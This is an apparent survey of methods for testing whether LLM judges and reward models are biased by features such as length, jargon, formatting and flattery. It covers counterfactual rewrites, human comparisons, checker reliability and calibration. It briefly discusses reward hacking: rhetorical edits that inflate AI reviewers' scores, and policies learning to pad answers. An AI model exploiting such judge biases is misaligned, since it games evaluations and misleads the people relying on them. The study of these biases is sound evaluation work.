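A program can edit an answer by removing bold type, tripling the spaces between words or adding a fixed closing phrase, but it cannot easily make an explanation more confident or a story sadder. Even when we know exactly what an edit changed, it may also have changed the answer's quality. For example, removing every line break from a piece of Python code will probably stop it from working.

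### Off-target changes in rewrites

A language model can edit nearly any feature of an answer, but it usually changes other features too. Shin and Sala tested their method on pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had added references. One original answer explains that night and day occur because the Earth rotates. The edited version cites National Geographic but also adds that a rotation takes 24 hours. A judge that gives it a higher score may be responding to the citation, the extra fact or both. The extra fact is an off-target change, which is an unintended change made while editing an answer to alter one feature.

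*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal edit as one that changes a single attribute, along with anything that change causes, and keeps everything else fixed. It describes making such edits as intractable and treats a language model's rewrites as approximations.

The instruction to the rewriter partly determines which feature the test measures. Reber and colleagues note that asking for a "more helpful" answer produces different edits from asking for one that is more helpful because it adds relevant information. Some texts can't sensibly be given the feature. When GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the final version described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". GPT-4o also sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it, until Reber and colleagues told it not to. Reading a sample of rewrites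 reveals mistakes like these, but small shifts in grammar or tone are harder to notice.

### How RATE uses a second rewrite

RATE, a method from Reber and colleagues, rewrites an answer to change one feature, then rewrites the result to change the feature back. It compares the two rewrites with each other, instead of comparing the original with the first rewrite, so that off-target changes cancel.

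The method estimates three quantities. One is the average treatment effect, or ATE, over all answers. The others are the averages for answers that have the feature (W = 1) and for those that lack it (W = 0):

ATT = E[S(X, Y(1)) − S(X, Y(0)) | W = 1]

ATU = E[S(X, Y(1)) − S(X, Y(0)) | W = 0]

The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the feature's average effect on the scores of answers that have it. The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) is the average effect that adding the feature would have on answers that lack it. If p is the share of answers with the feature, then the average treatment effect over all answers is ATE = p · ATT + (1 − p) · ATU. The ATT matters most to someone who plans to remove the feature, and the ATU to someone who worries that a model will learn to add it.

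Let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of answer y that adds the feature if w = 1 and removes it if w = 0. The single-rewrite estimator averages these differences:

S(y) − S(Re(y, 0)) for an answer with the feature

S(Re(y, 1)) − S(y) for an answer without it

The double-rewrite estimator replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite:

S(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − S(Re(y, 0)) for an answer with the feature

S(Re(y, 1)) − S(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) for an answer without it

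Reber and colleagues illustrate the difference with film reviews and a feature that should not matter, whether a review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words in the reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote one of these reviews to start with a consonant, and rewrote the result to start with a vowel again.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
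| Original ("It wsa great to see smoe…") | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite ("Great to see some…") | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite ("It was great to see some…") | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by two points. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. GPT-4o had corrected the typos in the first rewrite without being asked, and the double-rewrite estimate excludes their effect because neither version it compares has typos.

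### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide an answer's features into three groups to find out when this works in general. W is the feature under test. Z contains features that rewriting never changes, such as the topic. The third group, ξ, contains features that rewriting may change by accident, such as typos or formatting. They then make two assumptions.

1. The accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. After a rewrite, ξ follows the same distribution whether the rewriter added the feature or removed it.
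2. The score is additive. It is the sum of one part that depends on W and Z and another that depends on ξ, so S = f(W, Z) + g(ξ) for a given prompt.

Take an answer that has the feature, and let v be its original value of ξ. Let ḡ be the average value of g after a rewrite. The true effect of the feature is

[f(1, Z) + g(v)] − [f(0, Z) + g(v)] = f(1, Z) − f(0, Z)

A single rewrite gives, on average,

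[f(1, Z) + g(v)] − [f(0, Z) + ḡ] = true effect + g(v) − ḡ

and two rewrites give

[f(1, Z) + ḡ] − [f(0, Z) + ḡ] = true effect

For the review with typos, the single-rewrite estimate is −2, all of which is the error g(v) − ḡ. For answers without the feature, the error has the opposite sign, ḡ − g(v), so the errors cancel in the ATE if the two groups are the same size and have the same number of typos. If only the reviews that start with a vowel have typos, half of the −2 remains in the ATE, whereas a simple difference in means would include all of it.

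Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the double-rewrite estimates are correct on average and become more precise as the number of answers grows. They present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, so the proof shows that imperfect rewrites can give the right answer but not that they usually will.

### Tests with known answers

In a larger test using the vowel example, Reber and colleagues varied the share of words with typos in the reviews that started with a vowel. As typos became more common, the difference in means and the single-rewrite estimate both moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

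A second test used a small sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, in place of a reward model. A review's length should have little effect on whether the classifier calls it positive. Reber and colleagues changed the mix of reviews in steps, from one in which length and sentiment were unrelated to one in which every long review was positive and every short one negative. The difference in means changed sharply with the mix. The single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate remained near zero.

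Another experiment measured how helpfulness affected the scores of ArmoRM, a real reward model, as the helpful answers in the data were made more complex. The true effect was unknown, but this change to the data should not have altered it much. The difference in means grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant.

These tests show that RATE can handle confounding in the original answers, but they provide less evidence about its first assumption. GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it changes the first word, so the vowel test meets that assumption almost by design. In the length test, a rewriter might add facts only when lengthening a review, but those facts would hardly change a sentiment classifier's score.

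### Length bias in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied both methods to leading reward models. The difference in means gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They conclude that much of the apparent length bias in these models may come from using the difference in means, because longer answers in the data also differed in other ways.

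This affects how we judge attempts to remove the bias. The company NCSOFT trained a reward model to correct several biases in an earlier one, FsfairX, including its apparent preference for longer answers. By RATE's estimate, the new model reduced the length bias less than it had seemed to, and it may have begun to penalize complexity.

In one of their examples, the choice of estimator changes the sign of length's estimated effect. A short answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching scored 0.113. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.127, and its shortened version of that scored 0.138. The single-rewrite estimate is +0.013, but the double-rewrite estimate is −0.011. GPT-4o had apparently improved the wording while rewriting, so the final short version scored higher than the original.

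The finding applies to the kind of length that GPT-4o adds when told to make an answer longer and change nothing else. In this example, GPT-4o mostly spelled out the same explanation in more words. The estimates could also be wrong if GPT-4o's accidental changes depended on whether it was lengthening or shortening the answer.

### When two rewrites give the wrong answer

If accidental changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, they no longer cancel. Let ḡ₁ be the average of g after rewrites that add the feature and ḡ₀ its average after rewrites that remove it. The double-rewrite estimate is then

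true effect + ḡ₁ − ḡ₀

Suppose a judge ignores length but gives one extra point for a useful fact. The rewriter adds such a fact whenever it lengthens an answer, and removes it when it shortens the lengthened answer.

| Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 6 points | Short, 6 points | Long with a new fact, 7 points | 6 − 6 = 0 | 7 − 6 = 1 |
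| Short, 6 points | Long with a new fact, 7 points | Short without the fact, 6 points | 7 − 6 = 1 | 7 − 6 = 1 |

When half the original answers are long and half are short, the double-rewrite estimate is 1 point and the single-rewrite estimate is 0.5. The true effect of length is zero, so the second rewrite has doubled the error. Collecting more answers would not reduce this error, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the judge has a length bias when it had correctly given higher scores for useful facts.

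Comparing the scores of the originals and their second rewrites can reveal accidental changes, since both versions have the same value of the feature. Reber and colleagues found that scores shifted between these versions when they changed the sentiment of chatbot answers. But this comparison can't show whether the accidental changes will cancel out. In the table above, the long answer gains a point after two rewrites and the short one gains nothing. The vowel test has the same pattern, since the review with typos gained 2 points and the one without them gained almost none, yet the double-rewrite estimate was right in that test.

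A rewrite can also remove content that the next rewrite does not restore. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a user asks for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original answer lists five. The first rewrite, meant to be less helpful, is a single sentence that names no songs. The second, meant to be helpful again, only adds a friendlier introduction. The original scores 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068, so the double-rewrite estimate is 0.009, compared with 0.043 for a single rewrite. The smaller estimate reflects a change in tone more than a change in helpfulness.

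The second assumption fails when the effect of the feature depends on something else the rewriter changes. For example, a judge might give an extra point for formal language, but only in texts without typos. If all the original answers have typos, making them formal would not raise their scores. But a rewriter that also corrects the typos would produce an estimate of 1 point, which is correct for the corrected texts but not for the originals the auditor wanted to study.

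### Control edits and both directions

A control edit can show whether the feature matters or whether any edit of that kind would have the same effect. Lukassen and colleagues added notes giving one of the assistants an identity, such as female or refugee. For the median typed decision model, these notes changed 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. A note describing the assistant as a software engineer changed 4, so the groups named in the notes didn't explain the effect. When a model rewrites the answers, the equivalent control would be a paraphrase that leaves the suspected feature unchanged.

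When a judge compares two answers, an auditor should also test the edit on each one, because testing only the worse answer can make a bias look like an improvement. Adding a fake citation to the worse answer raised the median typed decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, because the citation made the model less likely to choose that answer. Adding the same kind of citation to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%.

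*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) tests AI reviewers of research papers with edits to six rhetorical features. Each rewriting model changed each feature in both directions, producing 2,880 rewritten papers in total. Every rewrite started from the original paper, which keeps errors from building up over successive rewrites. The study reports score changes relative to the original, but comparing the two directions can be more informative. Suppose a paper scores 6, a version with stronger claims 7.5 and a version with weaker claims 6.5. Both rewrites raised the score, perhaps by polishing the prose. If the polish was equal in both, which is again RATE's first assumption, the 1-point difference between them leaves out its effect.

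Wang and colleagues used several rewriters, which helps when the rewriters make different mistakes. But if every rewriter also corrects typos, their agreement isn't evidence that the feature caused the effect.

### Checking the edits

Smaller edits are easier to check. He and colleagues first have a model decide whether a feature applies to an answer and find the passage that shows it, and then edit the answer. They had two models score each edit from 1 to 10 on how well it made the intended change and preserved the rest of the answer. One of the two, GPT-5-mini, had also written the edits.

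Models that check edits can miss a change in meaning when it comes with many harmless changes. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested this by altering a claim in the same way, either alone or as part of a broader rewrite. One edit replaced "often" with "always" in a sentence about mistaking familiarity for understanding. DeepSeek rejected this edit on its own but approved the broader rewrite, describing the change as minor.

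The broader rewrite raised the four checkers' rates of wrong approval by 23 to 60 percentage points. Gemma approved 61 of the 77 passages altered this way. Giving the checkers a checklist reduced wrong approvals to one or none for three of them, but Gemma still approved 19 of 80. A checklist also requires someone to anticipate the kinds of change that matter.

Judges' verdicts can help identify edits that need further checking. When Lukassen and colleagues tested emotional rewrites on language models, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in which verdicts changed. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. Those that changed almost every verdict may have exposed a shared bias or made the answers worse, and Lukassen and colleagues conclude that only human judgments of the same answers could settle which.

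## How to establish that an edit left quality unchanged

To tell whether an edit exposed a judge's bias or changed the answer's quality, an auditor needs evidence about quality that doesn't come from that judge. A program can sometimes provide it. Otherwise it has to come from people or another model, whose mistakes can hide a bias or make an unbiased judge look biased.

### Quality that a program can check

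Unchanged quality is easiest to establish for code, because renaming a variable or rewriting a comment doesn't change what a program does, and an auditor can check this by running both versions on the same inputs. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang et al., 2025) tested judges on equivalent programs that differed in features such as variable names, comments and formatting. Every judge gave some versions inflated scores and others unfairly low ones, even when prompted to write test cases before scoring.

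Running code shows whether it is correct but not whether it is readable, and most essays and advice have no equivalent test.

### Asking people to compare both versions

For open-ended answers, an auditor can ask people to compare both versions. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, structure (such as lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o used RATE's double rewrites to write 100 counterfactual pairs, with the feature exaggerated in one version and toned down in the other. Three people then chose the better version or called a tie, and the majority decided. For vagueness, which involved technical questions, the researchers did the comparisons themselves.

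Bharadwaj and colleagues, who presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026, report two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the exaggerated version

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the judge disagrees with the human majority

The study tested four reward models and three prompted judges. The models preferred the exaggerated version in over 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. The features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's preferences.

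A reward model's skew is hard to interpret without the human preference rate for comparison. Reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9%. The models' rate would look neutral if the two versions were equally good. For length, reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and people chose it in 33.7%.

So these edits changed quality, at least as people saw it. The longer version of one sentence about exercise, for example, also recommends at least 30 minutes a day. For vagueness, GPT-4o was told to cover more topics without enough detail, which should make most answers worse. The comparison still works because people and models judged the same pairs. The evidence of a length bias is the gap of 26 percentage points between them, rather than the 60.1% alone.

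Miscalibration is harder to interpret because people often disagreed with one another. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a split vote as 2/3, which gave 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three people tossing coins to choose between the versions would average 75%. Allowing ties lowers that chance figure somewhat, but a majority vote on any one pair is still weak evidence, and even an unbiased judge would often disagree with it. The overall human preference for shorter answers is more reliable because it averages over 89 pairs, though its margin of error is about 10 points.

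### When people like style too

Under this standard, a judge that shares people's stylistic preferences counts as unbiased. Reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. That is reassuring if the criterion is what users like, but if it is correctness, formatting may be swaying both, and comparing them can't reveal it.

Preferences recorded in ordinary data are an even worse standard. In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it, compared with 20.9% in the controlled pairs. One plausible reason is that answers with jargon also tended to contain more expert knowledge. Human votes can therefore be confounded in the same way as a judge's scores.

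The standard also depends on whose preferences an auditor uses. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three human preference datasets validated the user's claims. They then calculated the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating, minus the share in which it was less validating.

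| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of the site) | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | −2.3 |

When a user made an invalid moral claim, Arena voters tended to prefer the answer that agreed with it, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the one that didn't. An auditor relying on Arena votes could therefore mistake a judge that favors flattery for an accurate one. The people, questions and instructions all differed between the datasets, so this comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

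Human raters can be tested for bias much as AI judges can. In a set of legal tasks where better answers also tended to be longer, *JudgmentBench* (2026) regenerated the weaker answer in 300 comparisons to reverse which answer was longer, then asked returning annotators to choose again. Their choices should reverse only if they were based on length. To reduce bias, researchers can also ask raters about the criterion itself, such as whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, instead of which answer they prefer.

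### Why a model's approval can be circular

Because human ratings are slow and expensive, auditors often use a stronger model to check whether an edit preserved quality. This can favor judges that make the same mistakes as the checking model. If an edit introduces a subtle error that the checking model misses, the auditor treats the edit as harmless. A judge that correctly lowers its score for the error then looks biased, while a judge that also misses the error and keeps its score the same looks unbiased.

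A model can also distort a test by rejecting good edits. Chen and colleagues wanted edits that made scientific claims too strong, for instance by removing a hedge. In an early version of their study, a model had to confirm that each edit had widened the claim. It rejected all 12 of the strength edits that had passed the other checks, each time identifying the change but classifying it as unimportant. If they had kept this rule, the test would have included only changes that a model could easily detect, and every judge would have seemed better at detecting overstated claims than it was.

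Using a different model as the checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors, so a stronger checker is not necessarily more independent.

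### Testing the checker

An auditor can find some of what a checker misses by testing it on edits whose effects are already known. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) did this while studying judges that rate edited photographs. They added cues such as watermarks, captions and stickers to the photographs and asked three models whether each cue affected the quality of the editing.

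The checkers were tested for false alarms on images that had only been resaved as high-quality JPEGs, and for missed changes on images whose edited area had been blurred or restored to how it looked before the edit. GPT-4o-mini approved 97.6% of the resaved images but caught only about 3% of the cases in which the requested edit was completely gone. Its approval therefore added little evidence that a cue had left the edit intact. Gemini 3.5 Flash approved 99.6% of the resaved images and caught at least 88% of the undone edits. It was the better checker, but it was also one of the judges under test, so relying on it was still partly circular.

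Human annotators also checked 30 examples of each cue. They judged that an inset magnifying the edited area had clearly changed the edit in 2 of the 30 examples and had changed it at least slightly in 11. They found no changes in the 30 resaved images. Huang and colleagues called the inset a borderline case and left it out of their main totals.

The other cues in that comparison, including the sticker, had no clear failures, but even 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The annotators considered only whether a cue had changed the requested edit, while the judges also rated overall editing quality and how well the rest of the picture was preserved. Adding an irrelevant sticker lowered the judges' ratings of editing quality by 0.8 to 1.4 points out of 10. The sticker may well have made the picture worse, even though it left the requested edit unchanged.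 Huang and colleagues acknowledge that separating bias from a deserved penalty would require people to rate both versions on the judges' criteria.

### Edits that should change the verdict

GPT-4o-mini looked reliable until it had to notice a real change, and the same can happen with a judge. This is why Chen and colleagues score judges on edits that should change the verdict as well as on harmless ones. The two scores are

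S = Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] for edits T that preserve the criterion

R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)] for edits T that change the criterion

where x is the original item, Tx is the edited one and J is the judge's verdict. S measures invariance and R measures sensitivity.

A judge that answers "well supported" to everything has a perfect S of 1, because no edit changes its verdict, but its R is 0. A high S therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum R. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. For both judges, S and R average 0.5, so a single combined score can hide the fact that neither judge's verdicts depend on quality.

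Chen and colleagues knew of no earlier study that measured sensitivity in judges, but *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) had already used both edits that should lower a score and edits that should not. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also includes both kinds. Chen and colleagues' main addition was to have people decide what each edit had changed.

R counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a tool that specifies in advance whether each edit should leave the verdict unchanged or move it in a particular direction. The tool doesn't need correct verdicts for the original answers, but its results are only as reliable as those specifications.

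Raising a judge's sensitivity can lower its invariance. In tests of judges that evaluate text and images, *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) found that simpler prompts generally handled harmless edits better than prompts that listed separate aspects of quality. The detailed prompts probably made the judges react to trivial differences. Comparing judges on R alone would favor those that overreact in this way.

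### Letting people set the direction

The criterion in Chen and colleagues' study was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example by extending it to a larger population. Others strengthened the claim by removing a hedge or a condition, or by adding a word such as "substantially". The edits meant to be harmless changed formatting, formality, word order or length.

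Chen and colleagues had one model write the edits and a model from another family check requirements such as unchanged facts. Three annotators then compared all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which was the original. They said which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported, and had to quote the words responsible. The researchers kept a type of edit only if pairs of annotators agreed at least 75% of the time. A majority of the annotators confirmed the intended effect in 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim.

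Edits to length caused the most trouble. The model had padded sentences with phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", which look like filler but add claims that weren't in the evidence. In a batch of 46 lengthened sentences, the majority thought 31 edits had changed the claim. After a program blocked such phrases, the number fell to 5 in a new batch of the same size.

The annotators still disagreed. One thought that describing something more precisely, as in "aerosols, the artificially designed particles", usually changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. Chen and colleagues dropped both types of lengthening from the study, so their measure of invariance covers formatting, formality and word order, but not padding. Even with a narrow criterion, careful readers may disagree about whether a longer version is equivalent.

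### What seven judges missed

Chen and colleagues asked seven judges for graded scores, then converted the scores into verdicts. For each judge, they chose a cutoff at which S was at least 0.90, so that a judge could not gain sensitivity by reacting to everything. The last two columns of the table split R by type of edit.

| Judge | S | R | R for scope | R for strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
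| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits (S) but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim (R). Llama 4 Scout tied for the best S and had the worst R. A test of bias alone would have ranked it among the best judges, even though its verdicts were stable largely because it detected few changes of any kind.

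All seven judges detected edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", more often than edits that removed a hedge (44.5% versus 21.0%).

The study covered four domains, but every edit concerned overclaiming in scientific sentences, so the figures may not apply to criteria such as helpfulness. None of the seven judges was among the strongest models of 2026, and a stronger judge might detect far more changes. To find out, an auditor has to include edits that should change the verdict.

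### When the test items are broken

A test can also fail because its answers are not what the auditor thinks they are. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a study of whether judges could tell true answers from invented ones. DeepSeek wrote both kinds of answer in Turkish, and the English ones came from an existing benchmark. One judge, GLM-5.2, picked the true answer 96% of the time in English but only 64% in Turkish.

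The gap remained when Ballı increased the sample from 50 items to 500. A plausible explanation was that an earlier GLM model had been trained mostly on Chinese and English data. In a controlled test, GLM's accuracy was 61% on Turkish answers by DeepSeek and 100% on Turkish answers by Gemini, which seemed to show that GLM had particular trouble with DeepSeek's writing.

The real cause was a programming mistake. The program limited the judges to five tokens, because they only had to answer "A" or "B", and it applied the same limit to DeepSeek when it wrote the answers. Ballı discovered this by reading DeepSeek's answers. Of the supposedly false ones, 81% were the start of a pleasantry such as "Of course", and 12% were identical to the true answer, so the judge had no correct choice in those cases. With a limit of 300 tokens, GLM's accuracy on DeepSeek's answers rose to 100%, and the effect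 disappeared.

The same mistake distorted a preference that was probably real. Ballı also asked judges to choose between a plain-text answer and the same answer with a Markdown bullet in front.

| Judge | Chose the bullet, Turkish answers of 1 or 2 words | Chose the bullet, Turkish answers of 16 words or more |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 43% | 81% |
| Gemini | 2% | 0% |
| GLM | 89% | 65% |

DeepSeek seemed to prefer plain text when the answers were short and bullets when they were long. The English answers averaged about two words, so the first results looked similar in both languages and hid this difference. Length may not fully explain the preference, because the long answers came from Gemini instead of DeepSeek. Ballı also showed the two formats in a fixed order, so position bias could have affected the percentages.

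Larger samples could not reveal the fault because every new item had it too. A mechanical check can reveal it if a program makes the edits. Ballı wrote a program to change the first number in each of 50 sentences and had it secretly skip 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its original immediately identified all 20. This kind of check shows whether the text changed, but not whether its quality did.

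When a model writes the answers, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 of them for every combination of model, language and prompt before calculating any results. If a share p of the items is faulty, the number one must read to have probability C of seeing at least one fault is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

A 99% chance of finding at least one faulty item requires reading 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. Reading 20 will almost certainly expose a broken pipeline, but about four times out of five it would miss a fault that affects one answer in a hundred.

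## Testing a suspected feature against trusted labels

Trusted labels are judgments of quality that an auditor uses as the standard for the judge, such as expert ratings or the results of running code. By adding them to a table of recorded scores, an auditor can check, without editing any answers, whether the judge makes different errors on answers that have a feature and answers that don't.

For a judge that compares two answers, the simplest check is to compare how often the judge picks the answer with the feature and how often that answer is labeled better. This check revealed GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer answers on LLMBar's misleading pairs. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, Xu and colleagues found no such preference. The judge picked the longer answer 55% of the time, and the longer answer was labeled better 56% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting changed accuracy only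 from 94% to 93%.

### The error left after calibration

Numerical scores need an extra step, because a judge's 8 out of 10 may not mean the same as an expert's. Calibration uses labeled answers to learn which label to expect at each score. The remaining error for an answer is

e = Y − f(S)

where Y is the trusted label, S is the judge's score and f(S) is the average label of answers with that score. If e is negative, the calibrated judge has overrated the answer. The test asks whether the average of e differs between answers with the feature and answers without it.

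If it does, the feature carries information about quality that is missing from the score. This can happen even when the judge ignores the feature. Suppose 80 of 100 padded answers and 40 of 100 plain ones are correct, and the judge passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whether or not they are padded. Of the 120 answers that pass, 96 are correct, so calibration maps a pass to 0.8. Of the 80 that fail, 24 are correct, so it maps a fail to 0.3.

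| Answers | Number passed | Average calibrated score | Share correct | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 padded | 70 | 0.65 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| 100 plain | 50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The judge appears to underrate padded answers, even though padding doesn't affect its verdicts. Because the verdicts are imperfect, calibration pulls both groups' scores toward the overall average, which underrates the group that is better on average (here, the padded answers) and overrates the worse one. A difference in the opposite direction, such as overrating the better group, is stronger evidence of bias.

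Comparing answers with the same label avoids this problem. Here the judge passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones in both groups, so it shows no bias. But this comparison works only if the labels cover everything the criterion does. If the criterion is helpfulness and the labels record only correctness, two groups of correct answers may still differ in helpfulness.

Calibration can also hide a bias. The judge in the boiling-water example gives correct answers 8 points and wrong ones 4, and adds a point for padding. Calibration turns every 8 and 9 into a 1 and every 4 and 5 into a 0, which leaves no error. The calibrated scores are fine for estimating how many answers are correct, but a model trained on the original scores would still learn to pad.

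### Causal Judge Evaluation

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a three-step method that uses the remaining error to decide whether one calibration works for several systems.

1. Collect labels for some of one system's answers and fit f by isotonic regression. This finds the function closest to the labels that never falls as the judge's score rises. It also keeps the average calibrated score equal to the average label.
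2. Optionally, add response length. A first model predicts the label from the judge's score and the length together, and isotonic regression then converts the ranking of those predictions into calibrated scores. Two answers with the same score from the judge can now get different values if their lengths differ.
3. Audit each of the other systems by labeling 50 to 200 of its answers and testing whether their average error is zero. If it isn't, recalibrate with that system's own labels or decline to report an absolute score for it.

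Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They calibrated on responses from Llama 3.3 70B. The other four systems were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and an "unhelpful" system meant to give poor and confusing answers. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the trusted labels.

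The table gives averages over samples of 500 to 5,000 prompts, with labels for 5% to 100% of the answers. The last column uses a scale from 0 to 1 and leaves out the unhelpful system.

| Scores used | Pairs of systems ranked correctly | Typical error in a system's average |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Calibrated | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Calibrated with length | 94.4% | 0.026 |

Calibration mostly corrected the scale of the scores, and adding length mostly improved the ranking. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the better ranking to judges' tendency to favor longer answers regardless of quality, but it shows only that length helped predict GPT-5's scores. Length could do that even if the judge ignored it, as with padding in the example above.

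In the audit, three systems passed and the unhelpful one failed. Its average error was −0.31, so the calibrated judge overrated it by the equivalent of 31 points out of 100, though it still ranked last. Something in the style of its answers may have raised the judge's scores. Part of the error could also come from the calibration pulling scores toward the average, because it was based on a much better system.

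In another experiment, Landesberg and Narayan used pairs of Arena answers and varied the share of positive labels in the calibration data. They kept the same judge and the same test data, in which about 51% of labels were positive. The estimate was 0.14 too low when 30% of the calibration labels were positive, and 0.14 too high when 70% were. A failed audit therefore shows that a calibration doesn't carry over to a system, but it doesn't show that a spurious feature is the reason.

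A system can also pass the audit when the judge is biased, because the audit tests only the average error. If the judge overrates a system's padded answers by 0.1 and underrates an equal number of plain ones by 0.1, the errors cancel. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing ten groups of answers separately as a stricter check. Someone who suspects padding can split the answers by padding instead, but this takes more labels. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels give a system's average error to within about 0.04, but the difference between 50 padded and 50 plain answers only to within about 0.08.

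Labels from GPT-5 would also hide any bias it shares with GPT-4.1-nano, such as favoring long answers. Tests that run code don't have this weakness. On programming tasks with such tests, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065 after calibration.

### A gain that comes from the judge's errors

An error that differs between systems can make a change look like an improvement. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works this out for a judge that passes or fails each answer. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. If a share p of a system's answers are good, the measured pass rate is

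sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose an old and a new version of a chatbot both answer 60% of questions correctly. The judge's sensitivity is 0.8 for both. Its specificity is 0.8 for the old version but 0.6 for the new one, perhaps because the new version pads its wrong answers and the padding makes the judge more likely to mark them correct.

| Version | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Measured pass rate |
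|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.8 × 60% = 48% | 0.2 × 40% = 8% | 56% |
| New | 0.8 × 60% = 48% | 0.4 × 40% = 16% | 64% |

The new version seems to be 8 points better, although it is no more accurate. If the judge had the same error rates on both versions, its errors could not have created this gain, because they would only shrink a real difference, multiplying it by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.8, a true gain of 10 points would appear as 6.

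Unequal errors can also hide a real improvement. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a new version raises the true success rate from 63% to 65%. If the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower for the new version, the measured success rate falls by 0.25 points. Testing more questions would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

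Labels from both versions solve the problem, because they reveal the judge's error rates for each one. The true success rate is then

p = (measured pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the old version, this gives (0.56 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.6, and for the new one (0.64 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 0.6, so the gain disappears. Correcting the new version with error rates estimated only from the old version's labels gives (0.64 − 0.2) / 0.6, or about 73%, which increases the false gain from 8 points to 13.

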